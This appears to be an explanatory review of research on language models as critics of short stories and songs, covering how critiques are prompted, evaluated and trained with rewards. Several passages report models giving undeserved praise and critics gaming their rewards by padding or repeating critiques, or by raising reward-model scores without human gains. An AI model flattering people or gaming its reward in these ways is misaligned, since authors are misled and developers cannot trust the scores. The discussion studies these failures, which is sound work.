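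The prompt can also state the critic's tastes. The grading prompt in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* describes a critic who dislikes clichés and "explicit philosophical musings". A reader who enjoys philosophical musings knows which comments to discount, and can change that description before using the prompt. If the prompt doesn't state any tastes, the critic's preferences still affect the comments, but the reader has to guess what they are.

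### Permission to say that nothing is wrong

Since the researchers knew which stories they had damaged, they could check the models' praise without asking anyone. They counted how often a model called a story "perfect as-is" and worked out what share of those verdicts went to undamaged stories:

precision = "perfect" verdicts on original stories / "perfect" verdicts on all stories

A quarter of the stories were originals, so a model that called stories perfect at random would have a precision of 0.25. Across all models and prompts, critics called 23 per cent of the originals perfect, compared with 13 per cent of the translated stories, 15 per cent of the swapped ones and 21 per cent of those with a missing sentence. The four groups are the same size, so the overall precision is 23 / (23 + 13 + 15 + 21) = 0.32.

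The two Bloomz models scored at chance, with 0.24 and 0.25. GPT-3.5 scored 0.29 and GPT-4 scored 0.40. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with 0.52, so nearly half of the stories it called "perfect" still had a planted flaw.

A high precision doesn't mean that a critic recognises good stories. Gemini 1.5 Pro called only 7 per cent of all stories perfect. Combining that with its precision gives the share of originals it passed:

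0.07 × 0.52 / 0.25 ≈ 0.15

It therefore suggested changes to about 85 per cent of the undamaged stories. Rashkin and colleagues didn't count this as an error, because even a sound story can be better. But an author who asks the same model about every draft will rarely hear that the story is finished.

The measure also assumes that deleting a sentence always makes a story worse. When a model called a story with a missing sentence perfect, the raters agreed 42 per cent of the time, so some of the deletions probably did no harm. When a model called an untouched story perfect, they agreed only 58 per cent of the time.

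Models differed widely in how often they called a story perfect when the prompt allowed it. Given "spot the problem" without examples, GPT-3.5 called 85 per cent of the stories perfect, while Gemini 1.5 Pro almost never did. A writer who adds this permission to a prompt should test it on a story with an obvious fault and on one they consider finished, to see whether the answer changes.

### A good critique and a bad one

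In one of the fables, a raccoon sees a beautiful face in a theatre, realises it is only an actor's mask, and tells the mask it's a shame it has no brains. Translation had apparently garbled the opening, in which the raccoon stumbles into "the theatre's collapse".

One model's first comment was that it is unclear what "the theatre's collapse" refers to. This is a good critique because it quotes the phrase, the phrase really is damaged, and the author can see what to fix. A later comment from the same model was that the raccoon should realise the face is a mask before he reacts to it. That comment is just as specific, but following it would ruin the fable, because the mask would never fool the raccoon.

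In its critique of another fable, the model complained of a fault that isn't there. A lynx catches a bat and won't spare him because she is the enemy of all birds. Later "yet another lynx" catches him and says she is the enemy of all mice. The bat tells her he is a bird, and escapes "once again". The story never describes the first escape, presumably because the researchers had deleted that sentence. A good critique would ask how the bat got away the first time. Instead, the model mistook the two lynxes for one and said she contradicts herself about her prey.

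### What planted flaws cannot test

Almost every reader who notices a swapped sentence will accept it as a defect, for example if a photograph becomes the family's favourite before anyone has taken it. Readers disagree more about an ending that explains the theme. Reader A relied on the explanation, while reader B disliked it. If a researcher added such an ending to a story and marked it as a flaw, a model's failure to mention it might reflect a taste like reader A's.

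Planted flaws therefore mainly test claims about fact and basic craft, such as putting events in an order readers can follow. They can't show whether a critic would point out things readers disagree about, which is where a list of critiques is supposed to be most useful. The StoryFeedback stories, at about 60 words, are also too short to have many of the faults that trouble authors, such as a slow middle.

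Models may have more trouble finding faults that nobody planted. Stahl and colleagues ranked 14 critics, with 1 as the best, by having a panel of models compare their feedback. With the open prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged a rank of 4.4 on the damaged stories and 7.9 on the originals. Ranks are relative, so part of the drop may be because other critics did better on the originals. The researchers suspect that Gemini catches obvious damage but misses subtler weaknesses in what people wrote.

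Five people with experience in writing or editing also scored some of the feedback from 1 to 5. Gemini's feedback averaged 4.40 for being specific, but only 3.61 for naming the main problem and 3.19 overall. Nearly 30 per cent of its overall ratings were 1 or 2. Agreement between the five raters was fairly low, with an alpha of 0.31.

### Invented faults

Rashkin and colleagues compared the models' comments with the raters' written feedback and found that the raters were more likely to say that nothing was wrong. The raters also commented more on spelling, grammar and coherence, while the models commented more on style and on things to add or cut. Some models called a fable unrealistic because its animals talked.

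Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, studied such mistakes by planting plot holes in stories. They took a fact from the first act of a story and had a model rewrite the story as if the opposite were true. Then they joined the original first act to the rewritten later acts. At least three people checked each result, and the researchers kept only the 70 per cent or so in which a majority saw a real contradiction. Half of the final 414 stories had no planted hole, so a critic that always reported one would be right only half the time.

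The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right about 76 per cent of the stories, the same as a group of undergraduate English majors. The students mostly overlooked details, while models also reported plot holes that weren't there. They treated a character's bluff as a contradiction, and magic in a fairy tale as a lapse in logic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called one story inconsistent because a character says he won't try on any suit more than once and then tries on several suits. In stories averaging 2,700 words, the best model was right 61 per cent of the time, and most models were about as accurate as guessing.

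Those models are now old, and current ones can follow much longer texts, but they may still see faults that aren't there. *ScreenProof* (2026) tested five leading models on pictures of app and web pages instead of stories. Each model correctly answered at least 28 of 31 questions about the rules of design. But when they had to find faults on an unmarked page, they flagged between 18 and 62 per cent of the real screenshots counted as clean. Some of those screenshots may have had faults that the researchers missed, but most of the false alarms were the models' mistakes. A model could know the conventions of fiction equally well and still use them to criticise passages that have nothing wrong with them.

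The best recent figures for stories come from Liu and colleagues. They had two models review 50 stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words, and another model check whether each review made only claims that fit the story. Nemotron's reviews passed 91 per cent of the time and GPT-OSS's 83 per cent. When a further model merged the two sets of reviews, the pass rate fell to 73 per cent, so merging added errors. The checker belongs to the same model family as Nemotron and may have favoured its reviews.

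Some apparent faults in a story are deliberate. *Lost in Stories* (2026) presents an automatic checker for contradictions in long stories, and reports that the checker can't tell a mistake from a surprise ending or from information that the author is holding back. A human reader can often tell which it is by finishing the book.

### Undeserved praise

A critic can also find too little wrong. Liu and colleagues tried three models as reviewers, and one of them, Qwen3-Next-80B, gave 93 per cent of its scores as 10 out of 10, although the prompt told it to score weak work low. The researchers dropped it. The other two most often gave 8 and 7, and agreed only weakly about which stories were better.

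Whether praise is excessive depends on the work and on who made it. Telling a five-year-old "Great job!" for a correct sum is kind, and telling an engineer the same is odd. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, build this into a measure:

excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

A model rates how strongly each sentence of a reply praises the person, their effort or their result, and the sum of these ratings is the praise given. A contribution warrants more praise the better it is compared with what one would expect from that person. The researchers fitted the formula to their own judgements of 1,000 replies. Two experienced schoolteachers who made the same judgements agreed with the researchers only moderately (a kappa of 0.45), so what counts as excessive praise is partly a matter of taste.

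By this measure, GPT-5.4 praised too much in 15 per cent of its replies and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 12 per cent. The rates varied widely by subject. Claude overpraised 0.3 per cent of chemistry answers and 42 per cent of answers to moral questions, and GPT-5.4 overpraised 54 per cent of answers to moral questions. Claude attributed a "poetic, contemplative quality" to the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance."

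The study didn't include fiction, but a story is closer to a moral argument than to a chemistry problem, because there is no answer key to check the praise against. Praise for a meaningless line is especially worrying for poets and literary novelists, who may take it as evidence that an obscure passage works.

Mackinlay, who publishes serial fiction, uses a prompt that forbids praise and asks only for what needs to change, because models otherwise drift back into encouragement. He finds it most useful for deciding what to cut. But the prompt also keeps the model from answering that nothing is wrong, so it probably produces more invented faults. *Next-Generation Large Language Models Still Aren't Beating "The Gap"* advises telling the model that somebody else wrote the manuscript. This plausibly reduces flattery, since the user no longer appears to be the author, but the advice rests on one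 novelist's experience.

*From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) describes a tool for essay writers that uses separate prompts for criticism and praise. To avoid flattery, the tool has to name a real strength and refer to details in the text when it gives praise. Similar praise for a story would show the author which passages to leave alone while fixing the rest.

### Working writers and their manuscripts

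The evidence from working writers consists mostly of single cases, but it covers book-length work and newer models. For *Human Editors vs AI Editing* (2026), LitReactor, a site for writers, gave Claude Opus 4.8 an early draft of a fantasy novel by Ali El Hajj. Claude pointed out a meandering sequence and an underdeveloped supporting character. Both criticisms were worth following, but El Hajj was already planning to make those fixes, so he didn't learn of any new problems. Claude didn't comment on the relationship between the two leads, which he considers the main thing to improve.

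LitReactor next gave Claude a passage from Sally Rooney's novel *Intermezzo*, which breaks the usual rules of grammar on purpose. Claude recognised that the passage was stylised, but still suggested adding a subject to a sentence Rooney wrote without one. It also pointed out an echo of an older poem and asked whether the change of tone was intended. LitReactor objects that this leaves the decision to the author, but a critic can't know what Rooney intended, and asking about a choice does less harm than correcting it. LitReactor missed that Claude wrongly attributed the echoed line to Gerard Manley Hopkins instead of Philip Larkin.

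In a third test, Claude found every typo LitReactor had planted. If the site had tested only planted errors, Claude would have looked like an excellent editor.

The author Lyn Alden had a similar experience with her finished novel *Stolguard*. She compares ChatGPT and Claude to a clever high-school student who skimmed parts of the book. Their responses got the gist right but contained a few factual errors, including a large one about what a character is doing across two interwoven timelines. Alden could dismiss that comment at once because she knew the book.

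People who haven't read the work can't do that. Film companies pay readers for *coverage*, a summary and assessment of a script, and some now use AI for it. A contributor to The Ankler, a Hollywood newsletter, estimates that AI saves a small company about three hours on each of roughly ten scripts a week. No Film School, a site for filmmakers, tried a coverage tool called Quilty and found that it listed the same mistakes several times and treated a screenwriter's clipped style as an error. The screenwriter would recognise the style and ignore the complaint, but a producer who reads only the report can't tell that the complaint is wrong.

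## Training a model to write better critiques

In addition to improving the prompt, developers can change the model itself by training it to write better critiques. They have the model write several critiques of the same story, then they score each one and adjust the model so that critiques like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The score is called the *reward*. The model learns to do whatever raises it, so the choice of reward is the most important part of the method.

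Suppose a critic says that a story needs a rival for its hero. A developer could reward the critic for:

- a comment that looks good to a judge who reads it next to the story
- a better story, once a writer has revised it with the comment in view
- both together, which means checking that the comment was sound, that the writer followed it, and that following it helped

### Rewarding critiques that look good

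Stahl and colleagues chose the first kind of reward. They wanted critiques that name the story's biggest problem (*priority*), would not fit other stories (*specificity*) and improve the story if the author follows them (*actionability*). They used the human ratings in StoryFeedback to train one reward model for each quality. Each model takes a story and a critique and returns a number from 0 to 1.

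The table shows how closely these numbers follow human ratings, as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Quality | Correlation with the dataset's ratings | Correlation with five new raters |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | 0.537 | 0.35 |
| Specificity | 0.865 | 0.53 |
| Actionability | 0.651 | 0.42 |

The reward models did best on specificity, where the original raters had agreed most, and worst on priority, where those raters had agreed least. All three reward models did worse with the new raters, who scored critiques of longer stories as well. They still matched the new raters better than a panel of three much larger language models did, most clearly on actionability (0.42 against 0.23).

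Rashkin and colleagues measured "actionability" by asking raters, "Does the feedback address a weakness in the story?" The best answer was "Every piece of feedback is correct." The actionability model therefore learned something closer to whether the comments are right than to whether they explain how to fix the story.

The critic's total reward is the plain average of the three scores:

R = (priority + specificity + actionability) / 3

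### Scoring a critique against its neighbours

A reward of 0.7 means little by itself, because some stories are easier to criticise than others. Stahl and colleagues therefore had the critic write eight critiques of each story and compared them with one another. The method is called group relative policy optimization, and it turns each reward into an *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

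The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards are spread. Training makes critiques with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Here is an invented group of four critiques of the story about Doug, Molly and the stray dog.

| Critique | Priority | Specificity | Actionability | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add more detail." | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −1.34 |
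| "Why post an ad if they mean to keep the dog?" | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| "Nothing stands in Doug and Molly's way." | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | +0.45 |
| "Nothing stands in their way. Let the owner ring just as Molly names the dog." | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | +1.34 |

The mean reward is 0.6. The four rewards differ from it by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the standard deviation is:

√((0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09) / 4) = √0.05 ≈ 0.224

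Dividing each difference by 0.224 gives the advantages. The first critique's advantage is −0.3 / 0.224 = −1.34 and the last critique's is 0.3 / 0.224 = 1.34, so training reinforces the last critique most.

The second critique, the mistaken complaint about the couple's ad, still ranks above the vague request for detail because it mentions the ad and so scores well on specificity. Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that their reward has no separate check on whether a critique is true. If the developer rewarded actionability alone, the four advantages would be −0.2, −1.4, 0.2 and 1.4, and the false complaint would rank last.

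Because the formula compares critiques only within a group, the least bad of eight useless critiques still gets a positive advantage. The formula also magnifies small differences. Rewards of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 give the same advantages as the rewards in the table. Late in training, when nearly every critique scores above 0.9, a small error by a reward model can determine what the critic learns next.

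### What the training changed

Stahl and colleagues trained three fairly small open models, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, on 908 stories from each of three collections. Besides StoryFeedback, they used moral tales averaging about 300 words and stories from a Reddit writing forum averaging about 735. The training didn't require human-written critiques of these stories, because the reward models could score whatever the critic produced.

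The average reward rose for every model on every collection. As an independent check, the researchers had the panel of larger models rank the critics. Gemma, prompted simply to list feedback, improved from an average rank of 4.28 to 2.96 on the Reddit stories. With the same prompt, Llama worsened from 7.35 to 8.70, although its average reward had risen from 0.83 to 0.94. The panel may have ranked the critics on qualities that the reward models don't measure, but over-optimisation would also raise the reward while worsening the rank.

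The five new raters gave 600 critiques these average scores out of 5:

| Critic | Priority | Specificity | Actionability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma before training | 4.23 | 4.81 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Gemma trained on all three rewards | 4.24 | 4.85 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Gemma trained on actionability alone | 4.45 | 4.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, not trained for this | 3.61 | 4.40 | 3.59 | 3.19 |

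Training on one reward helped more than training on all three, which helped a little. The share of overall scores at 1 or 2 fell from 14.6 per cent for untrained Gemma to 7.5 per cent for the researchers' approach. Those low scores cover generic critiques as well as false ones, so the drop doesn't show how much less often the model invented faults.

The priority results are the most worrying. Training on all three rewards raised the reward model's priority score for Gemma from 0.67 to 0.93 on StoryFeedback, and by about 0.16 on the other two collections. Human ratings of priority barely changed, from 4.23 to 4.24. Untrained Gemma's rating left limited room for improvement, but the critic trained on actionability alone reached 4.45. Much of what Gemma learned about priority from all three rewards therefore seems to have raised the reward model's scores but not people's ratings.

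To separate the effects of the rewards, the researchers trained versions of Gemma on single rewards and on pairs, and had the panel rank eight versions, including the untrained one. The version trained on actionability alone ranked first on all three collections, with average ranks of 3.08, 2.15 and 3.10. The version trained on priority alone ranked last on two of them, below the untrained model. Removing actionability from the full reward also worsened the average rank on every collection, from 4.03 to 5.71 on StoryFeedback.

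Stahl and colleagues conclude that actionability has the most influence on which feedback people and models prefer. In the human scores, actionability correlated most strongly with the overall score (a rank correlation of 0.56), followed by priority (0.45) and specificity (0.23). Part of this correlation comes from the wording of the instructions. Raters were supposed to give the top overall score to feedback that offers "a clear path forward", and actionability was defined as providing "a clear path" to improvement. The panel's rankings are better evidence, although its prompt also asked whether following the feedback would improve the story.

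The priority reward may have done badly because a list needed only one comment that named the biggest problem, so a critic could score well by complaining about many things. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which a model rewarded for covering the points in human critiques learned to write far too many critiques. If a person makes 3 points and the model makes 30 that include them, the model covers 100 per cent of the person's points, although only 10 per cent of its own points match.

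The researchers switched to a reward that also penalises unmatched points. After long training, the model began to repeat the same critiques, which raised the reward while its final judgements got worse. The researchers then told the judge that compared the critiques to check for repetition first. A reward for critiques that look good needs a fix like this each time the model finds a new way to raise its score without writing better critiques.

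### Rewarding the revision

None of the raters in these studies revised a story, so their scores can't show whether the critiques lead to better writing. Other researchers have rewarded the critic for the result of the revision instead.

*RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) is an early version. It trained a critic to comment on the work of GPT-3, a model more than 200 times the critic's size, and GPT-3 then revised that work. For summaries and step-by-step plans, the critic earned more reward when the revision shared more words and phrases with a reference answer. The method improved results by up to 10 per cent over other ways of producing critiques. It suits fiction poorly, because a story has no reference version and a good revision might share few phrases with anyone else's.

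Nair, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Loop*, used grades instead of a reference answer to train a critic. They collected 363 essays from an economics course at the University of Michigan, along with classmates' comments and the students' revisions, and used them to train language models to revise essays as students do. The critic wrote several sets of feedback on an essay, a simulated student revised the essay with each, and GPT-4 graded the revisions by the course's rubric. They then trained the critic to favour the feedback that led to the best revision over the feedback that led to the worst.

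The study shows that feedback can score lower for teaching quality and still lead to better revisions. GPT-4 also rated the feedback itself for teaching quality, such as whether it encourages students to find their own solutions. Feedback from a critic trained only to imitate the classmates' comments scored 63.1, compared with 72.5 for feedback written by GPT-4. But essays revised with the imitated comments averaged 79.4, compared with 77.0 for essays revised with GPT-4's feedback. Nair and colleagues suggest that blunt, explicit comments score lower for teaching quality but are easier to apply.

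The reward for revisions added little. The best trained critic scored 80.0, only 0.6 above the one that imitated classmates, although its feedback looked much better. The simulated students were also poor substitutes for real ones. In ten essays that a person checked by hand, real students made an average of 4.5 changes that followed the feedback, while the simulated ones made between 1.1 and 3.6.

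Training also reduced praise in the feedback, presumably because praise gives a simulated student nothing to revise. Nair and colleagues say earlier research on teaching supports this change. But writers can use praise too, and a critic rewarded for revisions gets credit for praise only if the revision would otherwise have spoiled the praised passage.

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, dropped both the rubric and the simulated students. A model writes a response, receives a critique and produces five revisions. A judge model compares each revision with the original twice, swapping their order the second time. The critic's reward is:

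reward = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

If the revisions win seven of the ten comparisons, tie two and lose one, the reward is (7 + 1) / 10 = 0.8. Averaging over several revisions keeps one lucky rewrite from deciding the result.

Yu and colleagues compared this with training a critic on a judge's preferences between critiques. Across 200 responses, people preferred the revisions based on the revision-rewarded critic's critiques in 47.5 per cent of cases and those based on the preference-trained critic's in 27 per cent; the rest were ties. The results varied by task. In question answering, people preferred the preference-trained critic's critiques (40 to 32.5 per cent) but the revision-rewarded critic's revisions (47.5 to 37.5 per cent). In dialogue, probably the most subjective of the five tasks, they preferred both the critiques and the revisions from the preference-trained critic. Each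 task had only 40 responses, so the dialogue result could be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that large gains in mathematics and programming carry over to stories.

Rewarding a critic for revisions can also make it suggest unnecessary changes. In preliminary experiments, *Critique-RL* (2025) found that this reward taught a critic to help correct wrong answers, but did little to stop it from helping to make right answers wrong. Critics already suggested changes to most of the undamaged stories in StoryFeedback, so rewarding them only for revisions could leave that habit in place.

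The larger weakness is that a revision can be better than the draft for reasons unrelated to the critique. A capable writer who rereads a draft will often fix something regardless of what the critic said, and the critic is still credited with the improvement.

### Rewarding both together

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tested all three kinds of reward with the same critic. They call the model that writes and revises the *actor*. A larger model judges the work, and what it sees depends on the reward:

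| Reward | What the judge sees | What the judge scores |
|---|---|---|
| Critique quality | Request, draft and critique | Six qualities of the critique, each from 1 to 10, which the researchers average |
| Outcome gain | Request, draft and revision | 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if they are about equal, 0 if it is worse |
| Combined | Request, draft, critique and revision | A single score from 1 to 10 for whether the critique was useful |

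For the combined reward, the judge first scores four things: the critique's quality, whether the revision follows it, whether the problem it targets has improved, and whether everything still fits the original request. The judge then gives a final score, and only that score is used to train the critic. The judge's instructions call for a low score if the revision improved "for reasons unrelated to the critique".

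Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The actor writes a draft.
2. The critic writes four critiques of it.
3. The actor revises the same draft four times, once for each critique.
4. The judge scores the four attempts, and the advantage formula turns the scores into training for the critic.
5. The improved critic comments on further drafts, and the actor learns from the revisions that a judge prefers to the drafts. This judge doesn't see the critiques.

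Kim and colleagues repeat the round three times so that the critic adjusts to the actor's new weaknesses. They call this *co-evolution*. Both models started as Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion adjustable numbers, or *parameters*.

The most useful test came before any training of the actor. The actor revised the same drafts for WritingBench, a collection of 1,000 writing tasks with an automatic grader, and only the feedback varied. The drafts averaged 72.33 before revision.

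| Feedback given to the actor | Gain | Gain beyond revising without a critique |
|---|---|---|
| None, just a request to improve the draft | 0.97 | 0 |
| The same general advice for every draft | 1.01 | 0.04 |
| Critiques of other drafts, by the critic with the combined reward | 0.55 | −0.42 |
| An untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | 1.49 | 0.52 |
| The critic rewarded for critique quality | 1.90 | 0.93 |
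| The critic rewarded for outcome gain | 2.11 | 1.14 |
| The critic with the combined reward | 2.78 | 1.81 |

About half of the apparent improvement from the first two trained critics would have happened without them. With the combined reward, that share falls to about a third. The shuffled critiques did worse than no critique at all, which is good evidence that the actor was responding to the content and that the critiques helped because they matched the draft.

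After the actor was trained, the ranking of the rewards was less consistent. On WritingBench, the actor scored 75.18 with the critique-quality reward, 75.63 with outcome gain and 75.96 with the combined reward, and co-evolution raised the score to 76.72. On the more creative part of HelloBench, the critique-quality reward scored 49.75 and outcome gain 45.14. The combined reward again did best, at 53.78, and it also came first on a test of long research reports.

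Three annotators compared responses to 50 of the WritingBench tasks without knowing which system wrote them. By majority vote, they preferred the co-evolved actor to the one trained with a fixed critic in 36 cases and the reverse in 5. They also preferred the actor trained with the combined reward to the one trained with the large untrained critic, by 35 to 7. But they did not compare the three rewards with one another, so the evidence that the combined reward is the best of them comes only from automatic graders.

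### A critique that looks better and helps less

Kim and colleagues also tried replacing a critic with a larger one from the same family while keeping the actor and the draft fixed. The judge scored the larger critics' comments 0.10 to 0.33 points higher out of 10, but the gain from revision rose by only 0.02 to 0.15 points, and two of the five actors followed the larger critic's advice less closely. Giving the same critique to a larger actor raised the gain by 0.31 to 0.56 points.

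In one case, two critics reviewed a martial-arts story about calligraphy. The smaller critic recommended adding a former rival, a link between calligraphy and freedom, and an ending that shows how the hero's journey changed society. The actor made most of these changes. The larger critic recommended making the symbolism, the antagonist's motives, the rival's story, the climax, the ending and the dialogue work together. The judge rated the larger critic's critique higher (9.00 versus 8.33), but the actor added a few symbols, left the rival out of the climax and kept the preachy dialogue. The actor scored 3.50 for following this critique, compared with 8.75 for following the smaller critic's.

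The researchers picked the case because it shows this pattern, so it isn't typical. The scores don't prove the larger critic was wrong about the story, and an experienced novelist might learn more from its advice than from a request to add a rival.

A critic trained with the combined reward learns which changes one particular actor can make. Kim and colleagues trained critics for three different actors and used each critic to help train Qwen3-8B. The critic matched to Qwen3-8B raised that model's WritingBench score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 and 2.29 for the critics matched to smaller models. This is a reason for human authors to be cautious, because a critic rewarded for suggesting changes that an 8-billion-parameter model can make may learn not to suggest the difficult rewrite that a novel needs.

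*R2-Write* (2026) combines the rewards more simply. It trains a writing model to find problems in its own work while it reasons. The model earns a reward for each useful reflection only if its final text also earns a positive reward. This stops the model from collecting rewards for elaborate self-criticism that ends in a poor text, but it doesn't establish that the reflections caused a good text.

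### Whose judgement the critic learns

Stahl and colleagues say that their critic aligns with the consensus of the people who rated the StoryFeedback critiques, which may not match an individual author's style or culture. All 64 raters were fluent in English and had to pass a quiz on stories that experts had rated. After each batch, Rashkin and colleagues checked how often each rater agreed with the others, examined the work of those who stood out, and replaced the ratings of anyone who failed. These checks catch careless raters, but they may also remove a few careful ones with unusual taste.

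Averaging the ratings hides disagreement as well. Take the invented story whose ending explains its theme, which reader B dislikes and reader A relies on. Suppose that two of three raters share A's taste and one shares B's, and that each gives 1 to a critique they accept and 0 to one they reject:

| Critique | First rater | Second rater | Third rater | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A character's name changes midway | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
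| The ending explains the theme | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

A reward model that predicts these averages will train the critic to mention the name but not the ending. B would then never see the critique that matters most to B, which is also the one that shows where A and B disagree. More effective training of this kind removes more of the comments that make a list of critiques useful to people with different tastes.

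Stahl and colleagues warn that their method may enforce one culture's idea of good writing and suppress dialects, unconventional styles and other ways of telling stories. If many authors follow the same critic, their stories could become similar, even if each revision looks like an improvement.

When a model is the judge, the reward reflects the model's taste instead of a person's, so it still isn't neutral. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 of their critiques and revisions. When it and the original judge both had a preference between two attempts, they agreed 77.9 per cent of the time, so the reward doesn't depend only on one model's quirks. But two models can share a taste that many readers don't. Both might prefer an unexplained ending and reward a critic for getting the explanation cut, even though the cut leaves reader A confused.

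Stahl and colleagues suggest retraining on different ratings, if they are available. This could work for a magazine, a school or a community with its own traditions, but hardly for one author, because collecting as many ratings as StoryFeedback has would take about 130 hours at the raters' median pace of 82 seconds per critique. A compromise that takes less work would be to reward the critic only for qualities that people mostly agree about, such as being specific to the story, and add a check on whether each claim is true. A and B could then decide for themselves which of the remaining critiques matter.

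## Critiquing music and music recommendations

People may want a music critic to judge whether a song is good or whether it suits a particular listener. A superb piano sonata is a poor recommendation for someone who has asked for no piano, while a plain guitar piece may be exactly what they want while working. A critic has to hear a song to judge its quality, and to judge it as a recommendation, the critic also has to know what the listener asked for and what they have already heard.

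### Judging a song

Most automatic judges of songs produce scores without reasons. Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MuseCritic*, trained a model that listens to a complete song, writes a critique in five parts, and then gives a score from 1 to 5 for each part:

- *Overall coherence* is how well the music and its mood carry through from one section to the next.
- *Memorability* is whether a melody, rhythm or line of the lyrics stays in the mind after one hearing.
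- *Vocal breathing and phrasing* is whether the singer pauses and breathes in natural places.
- *Clarity of structure* is how easily a listener can tell the verse, chorus and other sections apart.
- *Overall musicality* is how enjoyable the melody, harmony, instruments and voice are together.

Some of these are easier to check than others. Anyone can hear whether a singer takes a breath in the middle of a word, but musicality is largely a matter of taste. The list is also written for music with a singer, so it wouldn't fit a string quartet.

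The songs came from SongEval, a collection of 2,399 AI-generated songs in Chinese and English. It includes scores from people with musical expertise but no critiques, so the researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write the critiques. They gave Gemini each song with the experts' average scores and told it to explain those scores, not reconsider them. A critic who knows that experts found a song dull will look for something dull in it, so Gemini's critiques give possible reasons for the scores but don't show that Gemini could have reached similar judgments by itself.

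Two music experts then listened to each training song and compared it with the critique. They looked mainly for claims that were false or that the recording didn't support. If either expert rejected a critique, Gemini rewrote it and the experts reviewed it again.

The rest of the training had three steps:

1. A smaller model that can process sound learned to write critiques like Gemini's, without seeing the scores.
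2. This model wrote a new critique of every training song.
3. It learned to predict the experts' scores from the song and its own critique.

When the researchers left out step 2 and trained the scoring on Gemini's critiques, the error more than doubled. They suggest this is because Gemini's critiques differ from the smaller model's in vocabulary and detail, so the scoring was trained on a different kind of text than it received in use.

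Six experts reviewed the finished model's critiques of 100 songs that it hadn't trained on, with three experts for each song. All three accepted 82 of the critiques, two accepted another 14, and only one accepted the remaining 4. This is good evidence that the model mostly describes what is really in a song, but weaker evidence that the critiques are useful, because nobody used them to revise a song. Nobody planted flaws in the songs either, so a critique could pass even if it missed the song's worst flaw.

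### Whether the critiques improve the scores

Zhuang and colleagues compared the model's scores for 200 songs with the experts' scores. In the table, the error is the average squared difference, so a score that is half a point off has an error of 0.25. The rank correlation measures how closely the model's ordering of the songs matches the experts'. Both figures are averages over the five parts.

| Scorer | Error | Rank correlation |
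|---|---|---|
| MuseCritic | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| MuseCritic, given another song's critique | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| MuseCritic, given the right critique but no sound | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| The same model, trained to score without critiques | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| An ordinary scoring model, trained on the same songs | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no special training | 1.31 | 0.57 |

Critiques cut the error by more than half, from 0.50 to 0.23, but they made no difference to the order of the songs. Without critiques, the model squeezed its scores into a narrow range near the top of the scale. A developer could correct much of that with arithmetic, by stretching and shifting the scores. The smallest error that such a correction can reach depends on r, the ordinary correlation between the model's scores and the experts':

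smallest error = (1 − r²) × variance of the experts' scores

The correlation averages 0.907 with critiques and 0.905 without, so in both cases the best correction would leave an error of about 18 per cent of the variance in the experts' scores across songs. The model seems to have learned from the critiques how experts use the scale, but not how to tell better songs from worse ones.

The model uses the content of a critique, since its scores got clearly worse when it was given another song's critique. It could rank the songs fairly well from the critiques even without the audio.

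The researchers also tested MuseCritic on 733 pairs of songs from Music Arena. The songs in each pair were made from the same description, and a listener had picked the one they preferred. MuseCritic agreed with the listener in 71.35 per cent of the pairs, which is one more pair than the best scorer that writes no critiques (71.21 per cent).

Songs from a generator trained with MuseCritic's scores did slightly better on nine automatic measures, by 0.01 to 0.08 points, than songs from a generator trained with the version of MuseCritic that writes no critiques. No listeners judged the songs, and five of the nine measures come from a scorer built on the same expert ratings as MuseCritic. The critique adds little for a developer who only needs to know which of two songs is better, but a songwriter could still use it to revise a song.

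### Creativity and checklists

A song can do well on all five parts and still sound like many others. In *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity*, Rossignol, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) doubt that a checklist can measure the creativity such a song lacks. One of their example questions is whether a melody contains a note outside the expected scale. A model trained to earn a "yes" could put one such note in every melody. They see no guarantee that training on these questions would make music more creative rather than just better at satisfying the checklist.

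They propose measuring three things separately, which they take from Margaret Boden's theory of creativity: value, novelty and surprise. For novelty, a program turns each piece into a list of numbers and calculates how far a new piece is from the ones the model trained on. Surprise depends on how likely each note or chord is, given what came before:

surprise = −log₂ P(chord | earlier chords)

Their example is the chord sequence C–G–Am–F–G, after which most listeners expect C. If C follows 80 per cent of the time in the music a listener knows, and A minor 10 per cent, the surprise is 0.32 bits for C and 3.32 bits for A minor.

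These measures are open to the same objection as the checklist, because a program that played random notes would also score high on surprise. Rossignol and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to enjoy a balance between the predictable and the new, but they don't offer a formula for combining the three measures and haven't compared them with human judgements. They cite a study in which 43 listeners judged unfinished pieces and gave novelty and surprise nearly the same ratings. They argue that a computer can separate the two in finished music even if listeners can't, but it is unclear why listeners should care about a difference they can't hear.

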